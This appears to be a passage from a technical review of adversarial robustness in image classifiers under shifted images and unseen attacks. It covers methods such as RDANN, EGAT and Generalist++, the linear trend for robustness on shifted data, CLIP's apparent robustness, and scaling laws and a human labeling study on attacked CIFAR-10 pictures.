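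An experiment with rotated digits illustrates the third term. The six domains were digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. Robust accuracy was above 95% when the unseen rotation was 30 or 45 degrees, but at the ends of the range it was lower, at 90.8% for 0 degrees and 89.0% for 75 degrees. For dataset shift in general, this suggests choosing training domains that surround the conditions we expect, which is close to the argument for using broad web data.

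RDANN, the algorithm based on this bound, is designed to shrink the second term. Two classifiers share one feature extractor. The main classifier learns to label attacked pictures from every domain. The other is trained to find the largest difference in loss between pairs of domains, and the feature extractor learns to make that difference small. If this works, no classifier that uses the shared features can be much more robust on one training domain than on another.

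Here are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4/255 to pictures from an unseen domain:

| Dataset | AT on several domains (%) | RDANN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 41.8 | 43.9 |
| PACS | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| OfficeHome | 29.8 | 27.4 |

Under PGD attacks, RDANN averages 53.3% across Zou and Liu's five datasets, and adversarial training (AT) averages 53.2%. Nearly all of RDANN's gain over existing generalization algorithms therefore comes from adversarial training, and aligning the domains adds almost nothing. A difference of 0.1 percentage points doesn't support Zou and Liu's claim that RDANN is superior overall.

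### Recent combinations

Two newer methods reportedly improve results under dataset shift, but only for clean accuracy. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine adversarial training with maps of the image regions that most affect the model's answer. Their method, EGAT, penalizes the model when an attack moves these regions or when they stray from a rough guide to where the object is. This is sensible because a model that relies on the object should lose less accuracy when the background changes.

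EGAT had the best average rank for clean accuracy when Chen and colleagues trained on one VLCS domain and tested on another. But they ran their attacks on pictures from the training domain, where the guide to the object's location didn't improve robustness. Average robust accuracy across the four VLCS domains was 62.8% with the guide and 64.0% without it. The guide may still help on attacked pictures from a new domain, but these results give no direct evidence of that.

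Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train several copies of a network, one on clean pictures, another on ℓ∞ attacks and, in the largest version, a third on ℓ2 attacks. The method keeps a running average of the copies' weights and regularly resets every copy to that average. With a ResNet-18, the three-copy version raised accuracy on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 75.2% to 77.8%, but Wang, Mo and colleagues did not test it on corrupted pictures that were also attacked.

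One of their results does bear on threat shift. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the two-copy version that never trained on ℓ2 attacks had 34.2% robust accuracy against them, compared with 26.9% for plain adversarial training. The two were almost equal against ℓ∞ attacks, at 24.0% and 23.9%. TRADES, the best older method, had already reached 31.2% on the ℓ2 test, about three points below the two-copy version. Still, ID robustness doesn't explain this gain against an unseen attack.

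### Combinations still to test

The studies above leave some obvious experiments undone:

- Adversarial training with a penalty like REx across groups of *pictures*, compared with a linear trend for ordinary adversarially trained models. Zou and Liu's RDANN is similar in spirit, but they had no such trend to compare it with.
- Adversarial training on several domains compared with training on one domain that has the same number of pictures. Without this, we can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data.
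- VR, HE or MMA trained on a billion varied web pictures, or AS with ΔCLIP as its robust half. Broad data seems to help with unfamiliar pictures and these methods seem to help with unfamiliar attacks, so the gains might add up.
- EGAT and Generalist++ under attack on shifted pictures.
- Unseen attacks on shifted pictures. Li's benchmark changes either the pictures or the attack, never both, so even HE's high score under threat shift gives little idea of how it would cope with a distorted picture of a horse in fog.

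## Whether data, architecture and model size raise robustness above the trend

Nearly everyone accepts that more data and better networks raise robust accuracy on shifted images. The three views first disagree about AER, that is, about whether this rise is larger than the linear trend predicts from the gain on in-distribution images. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing published models that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one respect.

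### One change at a time

The comparison for extra data used three WideResNet-70-16 models from Gowal's group. One was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, one on CIFAR-10 and synthetic images, and one on CIFAR-10 and extra photographs.

Augmentation randomly alters the training images to add variety, usually by cropping them. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, TrivialAugment (TA) applies one randomly chosen transformation at a random strength, and IDBH combines several transformations. Each augmentation score below is the average for two models, a ViT-B (a vision transformer) and a WideResNet-34-10.

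The four network designs are ImageNet models from a single group. The scores for model size are averages over three model families: WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and ResNets and ConvNeXts on ImageNet. Rows are comparable only within a group of rows, because the groups use different datasets. Robust accuracies are in percent.

| Change | Version | ID | Dataset shift | AER | Threat shift | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
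| Extra data | None | 57.24 | 35.90 | +0.30 | 29.39 | −2.18 |
| | Synthetic | 66.24 | 42.76 | +0.74 | 33.65 | −2.13 |
| | Real | 66.03 | 42.58 | +0.71 | 34.00 | −1.67 |
| Augmentation | Random crop | 49.72 | 30.20 | −0.04 | 26.92 | −1.14 |
| | CutMix | 50.67 | 30.80 | −0.12 | 29.49 | +1.00 |
| | TA | 50.40 | 31.25 | +0.54 | 29.51 | +1.14 |
| | IDBH | 53.56 | 32.54 | −0.44 | 29.59 | −0.27 |
| Design | ResNet-152 | 43.62 | 14.13 | −1.26 | 17.23 | −3.47 |
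| | ConvNeXt-B | 56.02 | 21.74 | +0.33 | 26.97 | −0.63 |
| | Swin-B | 56.26 | 21.45 | −0.07 | 27.02 | −0.72 |
| | ViT-B | 45.90 | 18.01 | +1.51 | 22.95 | +0.98 |
| Size | Small | 48.52 | 22.37 | −0.20 | 24.74 | +0.33 |
| | Medium | 53.44 | 25.07 | −0.16 | 26.28 | −0.77 |
| | Large | 55.42 | 26.22 | −0.01 | 26.37 | −1.77 |

Training on synthetic images raised ID robust accuracy by 9.0 points and robust accuracy under dataset shift by 6.9. The trend's slope of 0.71 predicts a 6.4-point gain under dataset shift, so AER rose by only 0.4. Under threat shift, the same model gained 4.3 points, almost exactly as the trend predicts. Real images did about as well as synthetic ones, with a slightly larger gain in AER against unseen attacks. The synthetic-data model comes from a later paper than the other two models, so changes in the training recipe may explain part of even these small differences.

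Augmentation raised AER more under threat shift (unseen attacks) than under dataset shift (unseen images). CutMix and TA raised it by more than two points under threat shift, but only TA raised it under dataset shift, by 0.6. IDBH gave the best robust accuracy under dataset shift but the lowest AER, because its ID robustness rose even more. It is also one of the augmentations whose models collapse under noise, which can only lower its AER.

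### Newer designs

Architecture made the largest difference to AER. ConvNeXt-B scored 7.6 points higher than ResNet-152 under dataset shift. The trend predicts 6.0 of those points from its higher ID score, and the other 1.6 are a gain in AER. ViT-B scored only 2.3 points higher than ResNet-152 on ID data but 3.9 points higher under dataset shift, and 2.8 of those 3.9 points are a gain in AER.

The vision transformer is therefore the only clear case in the table where most of an improvement under shift is a rise above the line. This doesn't seem to be due to chance in one group's training, because a ViT-B from Singh's group in the same benchmark is also above the line implied by the published AERs, by about 2.7 points. That model has 48.3% ID robust accuracy and 20.4% under dataset shift.

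However, both transformers have lower robust accuracy on shifted pictures than ConvNeXt-B from Liu's group, which scores 21.7%. The advantage also shrinks as transformers improve on familiar pictures. Another ViT-B from Singh's group replaces the step that cuts the picture into patches with a few convolutional layers. Its ID score is 6.6 points higher than the plain ViT-B's, but its score under dataset shift is only 1.3 points higher, so its AER is about 0.9 instead of 2.7. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and the other three designs have 87 to 89 million, so the comparison with ResNet also partly reflects size.

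### Larger networks

On average, going from small to large networks raised AER by 0.2 points under dataset shift and lowered it by 2.1 points under threat shift. The gain under dataset shift is weak evidence that size helps, because AER rose by 1.2 points for the ConvNeXts, hardly changed for the WideResNets and fell by 0.7 points for the ResNets.

Under threat shift, AER fell in all three families. Among the WideResNets, the largest model (415 million parameters) has an ID robust accuracy 3.9 points higher than the smallest (36 million). The trend for unseen attacks has a slope of about 0.47, so the largest model's average score on those attacks should be 1.8 points higher. It is only 0.3 points higher, so AER falls by about 1.6 points. The reason may be that a larger network has more capacity to fit the particular attack it trains against, but these scores alone are not enough to tell.

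Li and colleagues wrote that scaling up "dramatically impairs" AER under threat shift. This may not hold in general, because the largest of three models has the highest AER in two other ImageNet families that are in their benchmark but were left out of the comparison. Measured against the same line, AER under threat shift goes from about −0.2 to −0.6 to +1.0 as Liu's ConvNeXts grow, and from about −0.7 to −0.7 to +0.2 for the Swins.

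The ℓ2 models on CIFAR-10 also don't fit the claim that AER falls with size. BDM's larger ℓ2 network is 1.3 points better than the smaller one on familiar attacks and 1.6 points better on unseen ones, where the trend predicts a gain of only about 0.7. AER does fall with size in some families, but not consistently.

### Two readings of the same figures

In the 2023 abstract of their paper, Li and colleagues listed extra data, augmentation and newer architectures among the things that "can improve OOD robustness", but in the 2024 version they judged that most such techniques bring limited or no benefit.

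Extra data raised robust accuracy under dataset shift from 35.9% to 42.8%, a useful gain for deployment. AER also rose slightly, but nearly all of the improvement is what the linear trend predicts for any method that raises ID robustness by nine points.

The three views disagree about AER, and the later description is better on this point. The highest AER under dataset shift in these comparisons is 1.54, for a ViT-B with TA on CIFAR-10. If a model with perfect ID robustness kept that lead over the trend, its robust accuracy under dataset shift would be about 68% instead of 66%. On ImageNet, the best AER in the comparisons would raise the corresponding figure from 43% to about 45%.

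An AER gain of 0.4 is also too small to be strong evidence. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the benchmark's fast attack can give results that differ from AutoAttack's by several tenths of a point. The differences of two or three points between network designs are harder to dismiss, particularly since transformers do better in models from two groups.

### Which unseen attacks ID robustness predicts

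AER under threat shift is harder to interpret than AER under dataset shift, because it averages over six attacks that behave very differently. The table gives R² between a model's robust accuracy against its training attack and against each unseen attack. The second column of R² values uses only public CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, excluding those Li's team trained.

| Unseen attack | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, all | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, public only | CIFAR-10 ℓ2, all | ImageNet ℓ∞, all |
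|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| ℓ2 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Across the full collection of models, robustness to one ℓp attack predicts robustness to others well, as Li and colleagues conclude, with R² above 0.7 in every set-up. Among the public CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, R² is only 0.46 for the ℓ2 attack but 0.91 for a stronger ℓ∞ attack.

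ℓp robustness carries over partly because an unseen attack can be easier to resist than the one used in training. A 224×224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of length 1 evenly over them, each value moves by only about 0.66/255, far less than the 4/255 the model trained against. The attacker can do more damage by concentrating the change, but the usual ℓ2 bounds are still rather mild for such a model. By Li's line for ImageNet, a model with 50% robust accuracy against the training attack should have about 63% against this ℓ2 attack.

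StAdv, PPGD and LPA don't limit how much a single pixel value can change. Warping an image slightly can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a light one, a much larger change than an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows. This helps explain why ID robustness barely predicts the robustness of ℓ∞ models to StAdv on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the relationship is stronger, with an R² of 0.52 for StAdv, but the slope is so shallow that ten more points of ID robustness correspond to less than one more point of robustness to this attack.

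In the ℓ2 set-up, removing the weaker models instead raised R² for the three attacks that ID robustness predicts worst. Among public models alone, R² rises from 0.51 to 0.79 for PPGD, from 0.40 to 0.61 for LPA and from 0.33 to 0.64 for StAdv. According to Li and colleagues, the models they trained and the public ones follow different lines, so a single line fits the pooled models less well. A model can therefore have a positive AER relative to the pooled line and still be ordinary among the models most like it.

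Robust accuracy on shifted images predicts robustness to unseen attacks slightly better than ID robust accuracy does. For the average over the six attacks, R² rises from 0.84 to 0.87 for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, from 0.75 to 0.84 for the ℓ2 models and from 0.93 to 0.94 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues suggest a deeper link between shifts in the images and shifts in the attack. The differences are small, and a few individual attacks show the opposite, but if the link holds up, a method that helps with one kind of shift might also help with the other.

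### Large gains that leave AER unchanged or lower

The web-scale AdvXL model's robust accuracy was 14.2 points above the previous best against unseen ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 points above it against unseen ℓ1 attacks. This is compatible with the finding that larger networks lose AER under threat shift, because a model can become much more robust to an unseen attack and still fall further below the trend.

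The larger ConvNeXts from Singh's group are a mild example. From the small to the large version, average robust accuracy against the six unseen attacks rose from 26.9% to 28.0%, while AER fell from +1.1 to −0.6. The large model is more robust to new attacks than the small one, but less robust than we would expect from its accuracy against the attack used in training.

The linear trend could account for nearly all of AdvXL's gain against the ℓ2 attack. AdvXL's largest model was 11.6 points better against the training attack than the best earlier model tested on images of similar size. On ImageNet, the trend's slope for the ℓ2 attack is about 1.1, so the expected gain is 12.8 points, compared with the 14.2 measured. This estimate is rough because the AdvXL test allowed ℓ2 changes twice as large as Li's benchmark did. AdvXL's ℓ1 gain can't be compared with a trend because Li's benchmark has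 no ℓ1 attack.

The model's AER over all six attacks could even be negative. If it gained 14.2 points against ℓ2 attacks, 8.8 against larger ℓ∞ attacks, 5 against ReColor and nothing against the other three, its average would rise by 4.7 points. Of these gains, only the one against ℓ2 attacks was measured. The ImageNet trend predicts an average rise of about 6.5 points for a gain of 11.6 points in ID robustness, so AER would fall by 1.8.

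The measured benefit of a design change also depends on the choice of attacks. Singh and colleagues found that small changes in network design, chiefly the convolutional layers at the start, help more against unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than against the ℓ∞ attack used in training. In Li's tests, which cover a wider range of attacks, the benefit is less consistent. The tiny ConvNeXt with these layers has an AER under threat shift of about +1.4, measured against the ImageNet trend, compared with −1.2 without them. For the medium-sized ConvNeXt, AER is close to zero either way, and for ViT-B it is about a point lower with the new layers. These pairs of models may also differ in other details of training.

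### Whether separate gains add up

A supporter of scaling could still object that Li's comparisons change only one thing at a time. Extra data and a larger network might each help little alone but together lift a model well above the trend.

To test this for two changes, A and B, we need four models: one with neither change, one with each and one with both. The interaction is:

$$I=\mathrm{AER}_{AB}-\mathrm{AER}_{A}-\mathrm{AER}_{B}+\mathrm{AER}_{\text{neither}}$$

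If I is zero, the gains add. If I is positive, the changes reinforce each other, and if it is negative, their gains partly overlap.

This calculation is possible for the augmentation models because Li and colleagues list every augmentation separately for the WideResNet and the vision transformer. Change A is the switch from cropping to TA, and change B is the switch from WideResNet to ViT-B. Under dataset shift, the WideResNet has an AER of −0.61 with cropping and −0.47 with TA, while the transformer has +0.54 with cropping and +1.54 with TA. The interaction is therefore 1.54 + 0.47 − 0.54 − 0.61 = +0.86.

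The full list also includes Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, and AutoAugment. The next table gives the effect of each augmentation on AER, compared with cropping on the same network. The interaction is the effect on the transformer minus the effect on the WideResNet.

| Augmentation | Dataset shift, WideResNet | Dataset shift, ViT-B | Threat shift, WideResNet | Threat shift, ViT-B |
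|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | −1.15 | +0.02 | +0.10 | +1.18 |
| CutMix | −0.89 | +0.73 | +1.34 | +2.92 |
| TA | +0.14 | +1.00 | +1.32 | +3.23 |
| AutoAugment | −1.29 | +0.15 | +1.33 | +3.03 |
| IDBH | −0.80 | 0.00 | +0.63 | +1.11 |

The interaction is positive in all ten comparisons. Four of the five augmentations lower the WideResNet's AER under dataset shift, and none lowers the transformer's. This is some evidence that separate improvements can help more when combined, and that averaging over the two networks hid this effect.

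The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison uses the same two cropping models as its baseline. If the transformer with cropping happened to turn out slightly badly, all five augmentations would look better on transformers than they are. ViT-B with TA has the highest AER under dataset shift, but its robust accuracy there is only 29.6%, compared with 31.6% for the WideResNet with plain cropping.

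On CIFAR-10, there is no sign that more data and larger models reinforce each other. BDM, which combines a great deal of synthetic data with a large network, lies about a point below the trend for dataset shift. The WideResNets in the size comparison, from Rebuffi's group, combine synthetic data with CutMix, and their AER under dataset shift is between 0.35 and 0.42 at every size.

Varied web data might have a different effect, but we can't tell from ΔCLIP whether its gains add up, because the developers changed data, model size and training together. Comparing many existing models doesn't solve this problem, because they usually differ in training procedure too, as did the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested.

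The AdvXL series comes closer to a proper test because it includes ViT-L and ViT-H, each trained separately on ordinary ImageNet and on the larger ImageNet-21K. On in-distribution images, the same calculation with robust accuracy instead of AER gives an interaction of +2.0 points, although the runs on the larger dataset were also longer. Running these four adversarially trained models through Li's benchmark would measure how data and model size interact in their effect on AER under dataset shift. Adding web data as a third dataset would show whether variety matters more than quantity.

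### Pictures that are unfamiliar only to some models

Comparing ImageNet models with web-trained models has a more basic problem, because Li's lines for ImageNet treat the standard ImageNet test images as ID. ΔCLIP learned from web images, so ImageNet is a shifted dataset for it. Its ID score may therefore be too low, and so may the OOD robustness predicted from that score.

The problem first appeared in work on clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that most of the accurate ImageNet classifiers clearly above the trend had been trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. But some models trained on extra data stayed on the trend, so quantity alone didn't seem to be enough.

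OpenAI's CLIP lost 6 points of accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lost 12. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of this smaller drop: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, its use in testing, and the loss function. Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of images by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

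To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained a CLIP-style model to match the pictures with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with their usual class labels. The captions did not make the CLIP-style model more robust, and it followed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet models.

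They also did the reverse with YFCC-15M, which contains 15 million captioned photographs. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names, used the matches as labels and discarded the rest of the text. Training on these labels without a language model gave results much like those of CLIP training on the same pictures. Effective robustness rose substantially only when the kind of pictures changed. This fits well with the adversarial results, in which synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures added quantity without much change of kind and raised AER by 0.4 points.

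*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such gains are robustness at all. It compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the ID test, most YFCC models were above the line for ImageNet models, but with held-out YFCC pictures as the ID test, most ImageNet models were above the line for YFCC models. Each group looked robust when the ID test suited the other group, because its low ID accuracy lowered the OOD accuracy that the line predicted for it.

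Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID tests, one for each source of training data:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\bigl(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\bigr)$$

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID tests. The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Expit turns the result back into an accuracy. A regression across many models gives the weights and b, and because there are two inputs, the trend line becomes a plane.

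Suppose both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.5. A web-trained model scores 40% on ImageNet and 70% on web pictures, and the plane predicts 43% on a shifted test. A model trained on ImageNet might also score 40% on ImageNet but only 15% on web pictures, and the plane predicts 17% for it. If both models score exactly as predicted, neither has any effective robustness. But if we compared only their ImageNet scores, which are equal, the web-trained model would seem to be 26 points more robust.

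Shi and colleagues fitted such planes to models they trained on ImageNet, on image-and-text data or on mixtures of the two. For the web dataset LAION, they used 107 models and a subset of 15 million images. R² for ImageNet-R was 0.22 with ImageNet as the only ID test and 0.98 with both ID tests. They also evaluated LAION-trained OpenCLIP models from other researchers, none of which were used in the fit. The table gives mean effective robustness in percentage points.

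| Shifted test | LAION models, one ID test | LAION models, two ID tests | OpenCLIP, one ID test | OpenCLIP, two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 | +22.6 | +1.3 |

Almost all of the apparent robustness disappears once the prediction includes the models' performance on web pictures. On sketches, a lead of nearly 40 points becomes a deficit of about one point. Shi and colleagues conclude that models like CLIP, used without further training, have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

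These results are for clean accuracy, but they bear on ΔCLIP because its clean accuracy is far above the lines that Li's team fitted to adversarially trained ImageNet models. At ΔCLIP's ImageNet score, those lines predict clean accuracies of about 38% on ImageNet-R and 24% on ObjectNet. ΔCLIP reaches 91.3% and 63.3%, though differences in test procedure may explain part of the gap. A model can't be robust on pictures it doesn't recognize, so much of ΔCLIP's lead under attack must depend on recognizing more of them. The OpenCLIP results make familiarity a very plausible explanation for ImageNet-R. They explain less about ObjectNet, where OpenCLIP's lead was only 6.9 points to begin with.

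To settle this for robust accuracy, we would need to attack ΔCLIP on held-out pictures from its own web dataset, and fit a plane to models adversarially trained on several mixtures of ImageNet and web data. Training these models would take a lot of compute, but they could be much smaller than ΔCLIP. If ΔCLIP were still well above the plane, it would have learned something about resisting attacks that carries over to unfamiliar pictures. If it were on the plane, its lead over ImageNet models would come from training on a broader range of pictures.

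The correction requires knowing what every model trained on, which companies often keep secret. It also assumes that the two ID tests are more like each other than like the shifted tests, which is doubtful when the web data already includes sketches. Shi and colleagues note that the usual shifted tests may no longer be OOD for models trained at this scale. In that case, using two ID tests corrects the prediction, but the score still doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar pictures. A better test would use pictures that are rare in both datasets, like the satellite images on which ΔCLIP did badly.

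A few models kept some effective robustness after the correction. WiSE-FT had the highest average in the LAION comparison, at 4.7 points. It fine-tunes a CLIP model on ImageNet, then averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Its effective robustness was 10.2 points on sketches and 0.3 on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because it is unclear what counts as the training data of an averaged model. But averaging weights adds no new images, so the result is a hint that a change of method can lift clean accuracy above even the corrected trend. Averaging the weights of ΔCLIP and an adversarially fine-tuned copy would be an easy way to test whether the method does the same for robust accuracy.

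## How far scaling can raise robustness on familiar data

On CIFAR-10, more data and larger networks have mostly moved models along the linear trend. If that continues, how much scaling improves robustness under dataset shift will depend on how far it raises robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The predicted upper limit of 66% under shift assumes that robust accuracy on ordinary images can reach 100%. After 238 training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that this accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of compute.

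### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The main law of Bartoldson and colleagues is:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images, which counts errors with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data.

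B′ and E′ depend on how closely the synthetic training pictures resemble real CIFAR-10 pictures. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A standard image-recognition network turns real and generated pictures into feature vectors, and FID compares the mean and covariance of the two sets. It is zero if they match and rises as they differ. It enters the law like this:

$$E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon},\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

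The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. The positive ε means that lower-quality images raise the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the negative ζ means that they also shrink the part of the loss that more images could remove.

The training runs used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, with almost no repeats. The images came from seven generators. Five were versions of the diffusion model EDM that built each image in 5 to 20 steps, with fewer steps giving cruder images. The other two, PFGM++ and DG, were newer.

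The researchers fitted the main constants to runs on DG images and the two quality exponents to runs on three sets of EDM images. The law then accurately predicted the losses for PFGM++ and six-step EDM, which they had left out of the fit. It fitted poorly when they included the five-step EDM images, which were the crudest.

A second regression converts loss into robust accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy here is measured under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give results about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack. Substituting E′ for L gives the ceiling for each generator, which is the accuracy of a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited images of that quality.

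| Source of pictures | FID | Calculated ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 70 |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 76 |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 82 |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 83 |
| PFGM++ | 1.76 | 83 |
| DG | 1.65 | 84 |
| Hypothetical perfect generator | 0 | 90 |

The plateau near 90% therefore requires an effectively unlimited supply of real CIFAR-10 images. With images from the best generator in the study, the scaling law levels off at about 84%.

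### Dividing compute between model and data

Bartoldson and colleagues measure the compute for adversarial training in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network from picture to answer. A ten-step attack takes 21 passes, and the weight update takes the equivalent of another 6. For their WideResNets, a training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for an ordinary language model. Much of the difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the picture.

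With compute C fixed, a larger network leaves less for data. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives:

$$N^*\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The exponents for network size and amount of data are both close to 0.5, so ten times the compute should go toward a network about three times as large and about three times as many images. Low-quality images shift the balance toward a larger network, because adding more of them helps little. For images from five-step EDM, a simpler fit gives exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the data.

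By this standard, BDM's network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with BDM's 70.69%, and needs less than a third of the compute to run.

Their best model has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, of which 300 million were distinct synthetic ones. For that size and amount of data, with an FID of 1.65, the law gives:

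$$L\approx 0.059+0.075+0.561=0.695$$

This corresponds to 73.7% accuracy under PGD, or a little under 73% under AutoAttack. The model's measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%, about a point better than the law predicts. The last of the three terms is by far the largest, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it.

### The price of the next few points

If developers divide compute optimally, the part of the loss that scaling can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.117, where C is compute. Halving it takes roughly 370 times as much compute. The table gives the compute the law implies for several levels of robust accuracy under PGD. The figures are rough because the published constants have only two decimal places. For comparison, the 73.71% model took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

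| Robust accuracy (%) | Operations, DG pictures | Operations, perfect pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 80 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 85 | unreachable | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 89 | unreachable | 1 × 10³¹ |

At 80% robustness, perfect generated images would help about as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. Improving the image generators is therefore a much more efficient way to raise robustness than larger training runs, as long as the generators have room to improve.

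Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips would need about 3,000 years to run that many. Under the scaling law, the best use of that compute would be to train a network of almost 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion distinct images.

The exact figure shouldn't be taken too seriously. Human accuracy in the study was about 90.5%, slightly above the law's plateau of 89.8%, so strictly the law predicts that scaling never reaches it. At 10³⁰ operations, the curve is about one point below its plateau and almost flat, so a tiny change in the target accuracy would change the required compute enormously. The more useful conclusion is that, under the law, even 85% would take far more compute than anything tried on CIFAR-10.

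### How firm the plateau is

We can gauge the effect of the main law's floor, E′, by comparing the law with a simpler fit by the same researchers, which has no floor and draws a power law through the best loss at each level of compute. For PFGM++ pictures and 10²⁵ operations, the simpler fit predicts a loss of 0.50, while the main law predicts 0.61. The researchers' third and most complicated formula, which also has a floor, predicts 0.63.

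These losses correspond to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their three approaches support similar conclusions. That is fair for how to divide compute, but the predictions of what the compute would achieve differ by as much as nine points, which is a lot. The third formula also has a lower ceiling for perfect pictures, at about 87%.

The conversion from loss to accuracy also adds some uncertainty. The plateau corresponds to a loss of 0.48, well below that of any model in the study, and nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear that far down. It can't stay linear all the way to zero loss, where it would give an accuracy of 126%. The scaling law alone is fairly weak evidence for a ceiling at 90% specifically. The evidence for a ceiling somewhere below 100% is much stronger, because it also includes what the attacked pictures look like.

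### People and the pictures that fooled the model

AutoAttack defeated the 73.71% model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each tried to label the attacked versions, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. The three people worked at their own pace over several days, then labeled the originals too.

On average, the people labeled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. Assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 pictures correctly too, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labeled 44% of the attacked pictures correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation. AutoAttack generated every change to fool the WideResNet, so these figures don't show that people or GPT-4 would withstand an attack aimed at them.

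Some attacked pictures no longer clearly show their labeled object. One picture of a horse, for example, came to look like a different animal. Bartoldson and colleagues call such pictures invalid. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong label. Most of the others showed nothing recognizable.

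This undermines the benchmark's assumption that changes within 8/255 never alter the correct label. If an altered picture now looks like a dog, a classifier that labels it a dog is arguably correct, but the benchmark counts the answer as an error. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for humans rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

Invalid pictures account for only part of the human error, since they make up 7.3% of the test set and the average person got 9.5% wrong. Some of the 2,629 pictures are simply hard to recognize at 32 by 32 pixels. The network misclassifies about 630 test pictures even without an attack. People were about 25 points more accurate on the original versions than on the attacked ones, which implies they got roughly one in nine originals wrong. So perhaps 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred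 without an attack.

### How much three people can tell us

The study is too small to determine the human limit precisely. All three participants belonged to the research team, so they knew CIFAR-10 well and probably knew what their colleagues expected to find. Three people are also too few to show much about how accuracy varies between individuals. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and put some of the pictures in an online quiz to collect more answers.

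How many pictures count as valid also depends on the number of participants, because one confident correct answer is enough. With 30 people instead of 3, far fewer pictures would fail, even if most people still found them misleading. A rule based on the share of people who answer correctly would avoid this problem.

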